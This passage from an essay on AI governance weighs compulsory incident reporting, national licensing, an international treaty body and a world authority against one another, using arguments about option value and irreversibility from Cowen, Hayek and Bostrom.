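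Compulsory reporting needs the least certainty. A legislature can repeal a reporting law that proves useless, and the law leaves developers free to try different things. Reporting can also help an overseer learn faster than any single company. If each of ten companies sees the same strange failure once a year, each may dismiss it as an accident, while an office that receives all ten reports will notice a pattern. In the earlier example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the value of waiting from −3 to +1, enough to make waiting better than giving up. Cowen accepts that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, so even he has reason to want better ones. But reports can't stop a fatal mistake, and they arrive late if the pacing problem is severe.

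National licensing makes sense for systems whose failure would be irreversible. A mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay, since the regulator can approve the system next year, while the harm from a mistaken approval might be permanent. For a school tutor or a shopping assistant, the same licence would mostly delay the discovery of faults that people could fix. Regulators can reduce this conflict between preventing harm and discovering faults by licensing a small trial first, but they still have to understand the systems well enough to catch mistakes that the developers missed. National licensing also doesn't protect a country from systems approved by its neighbours. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that obeying national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among nations, with the most optimistic government deciding for the rest.

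An international treaty body is the natural remedy when one country's failure would harm all the others. It could make waiting a real option, because rivals would wait together. It would be a poor judge of fast-moving research, for the reasons Hayek gave about distant planners, so it would do better to enforce a few simple limits on things inspectors can count, such as advanced chips. Its voting rule would matter a great deal, because a halt might never begin if any single member could block it, and could outlast the danger if any single member could block a decision to resume. States can usually leave a treaty, which makes it a less reliable protection against disaster but also lets them withdraw if the treaty turns out to be a mistake.

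A world authority might be impossible to undo, as Bostrom warned a bad singleton could be, and automated armies and offices would make it even harder to resist. The reasoning behind option value therefore applies to the authority as well as to the machines. People who don't know how a government will turn out should hesitate to make it irremovable, just as they should hesitate to make an irreversible commitment to a technology they don't understand. To justify such an authority, its advocates would need good evidence that a single failure could ruin everyone and that no treaty could prevent it. The vulnerable world hypothesis describes a world in which both might be true. Whether we live in such a world depends on particular technologies and how hard they are to control, so we can't settle the question just by pointing out that the future is unpredictable.
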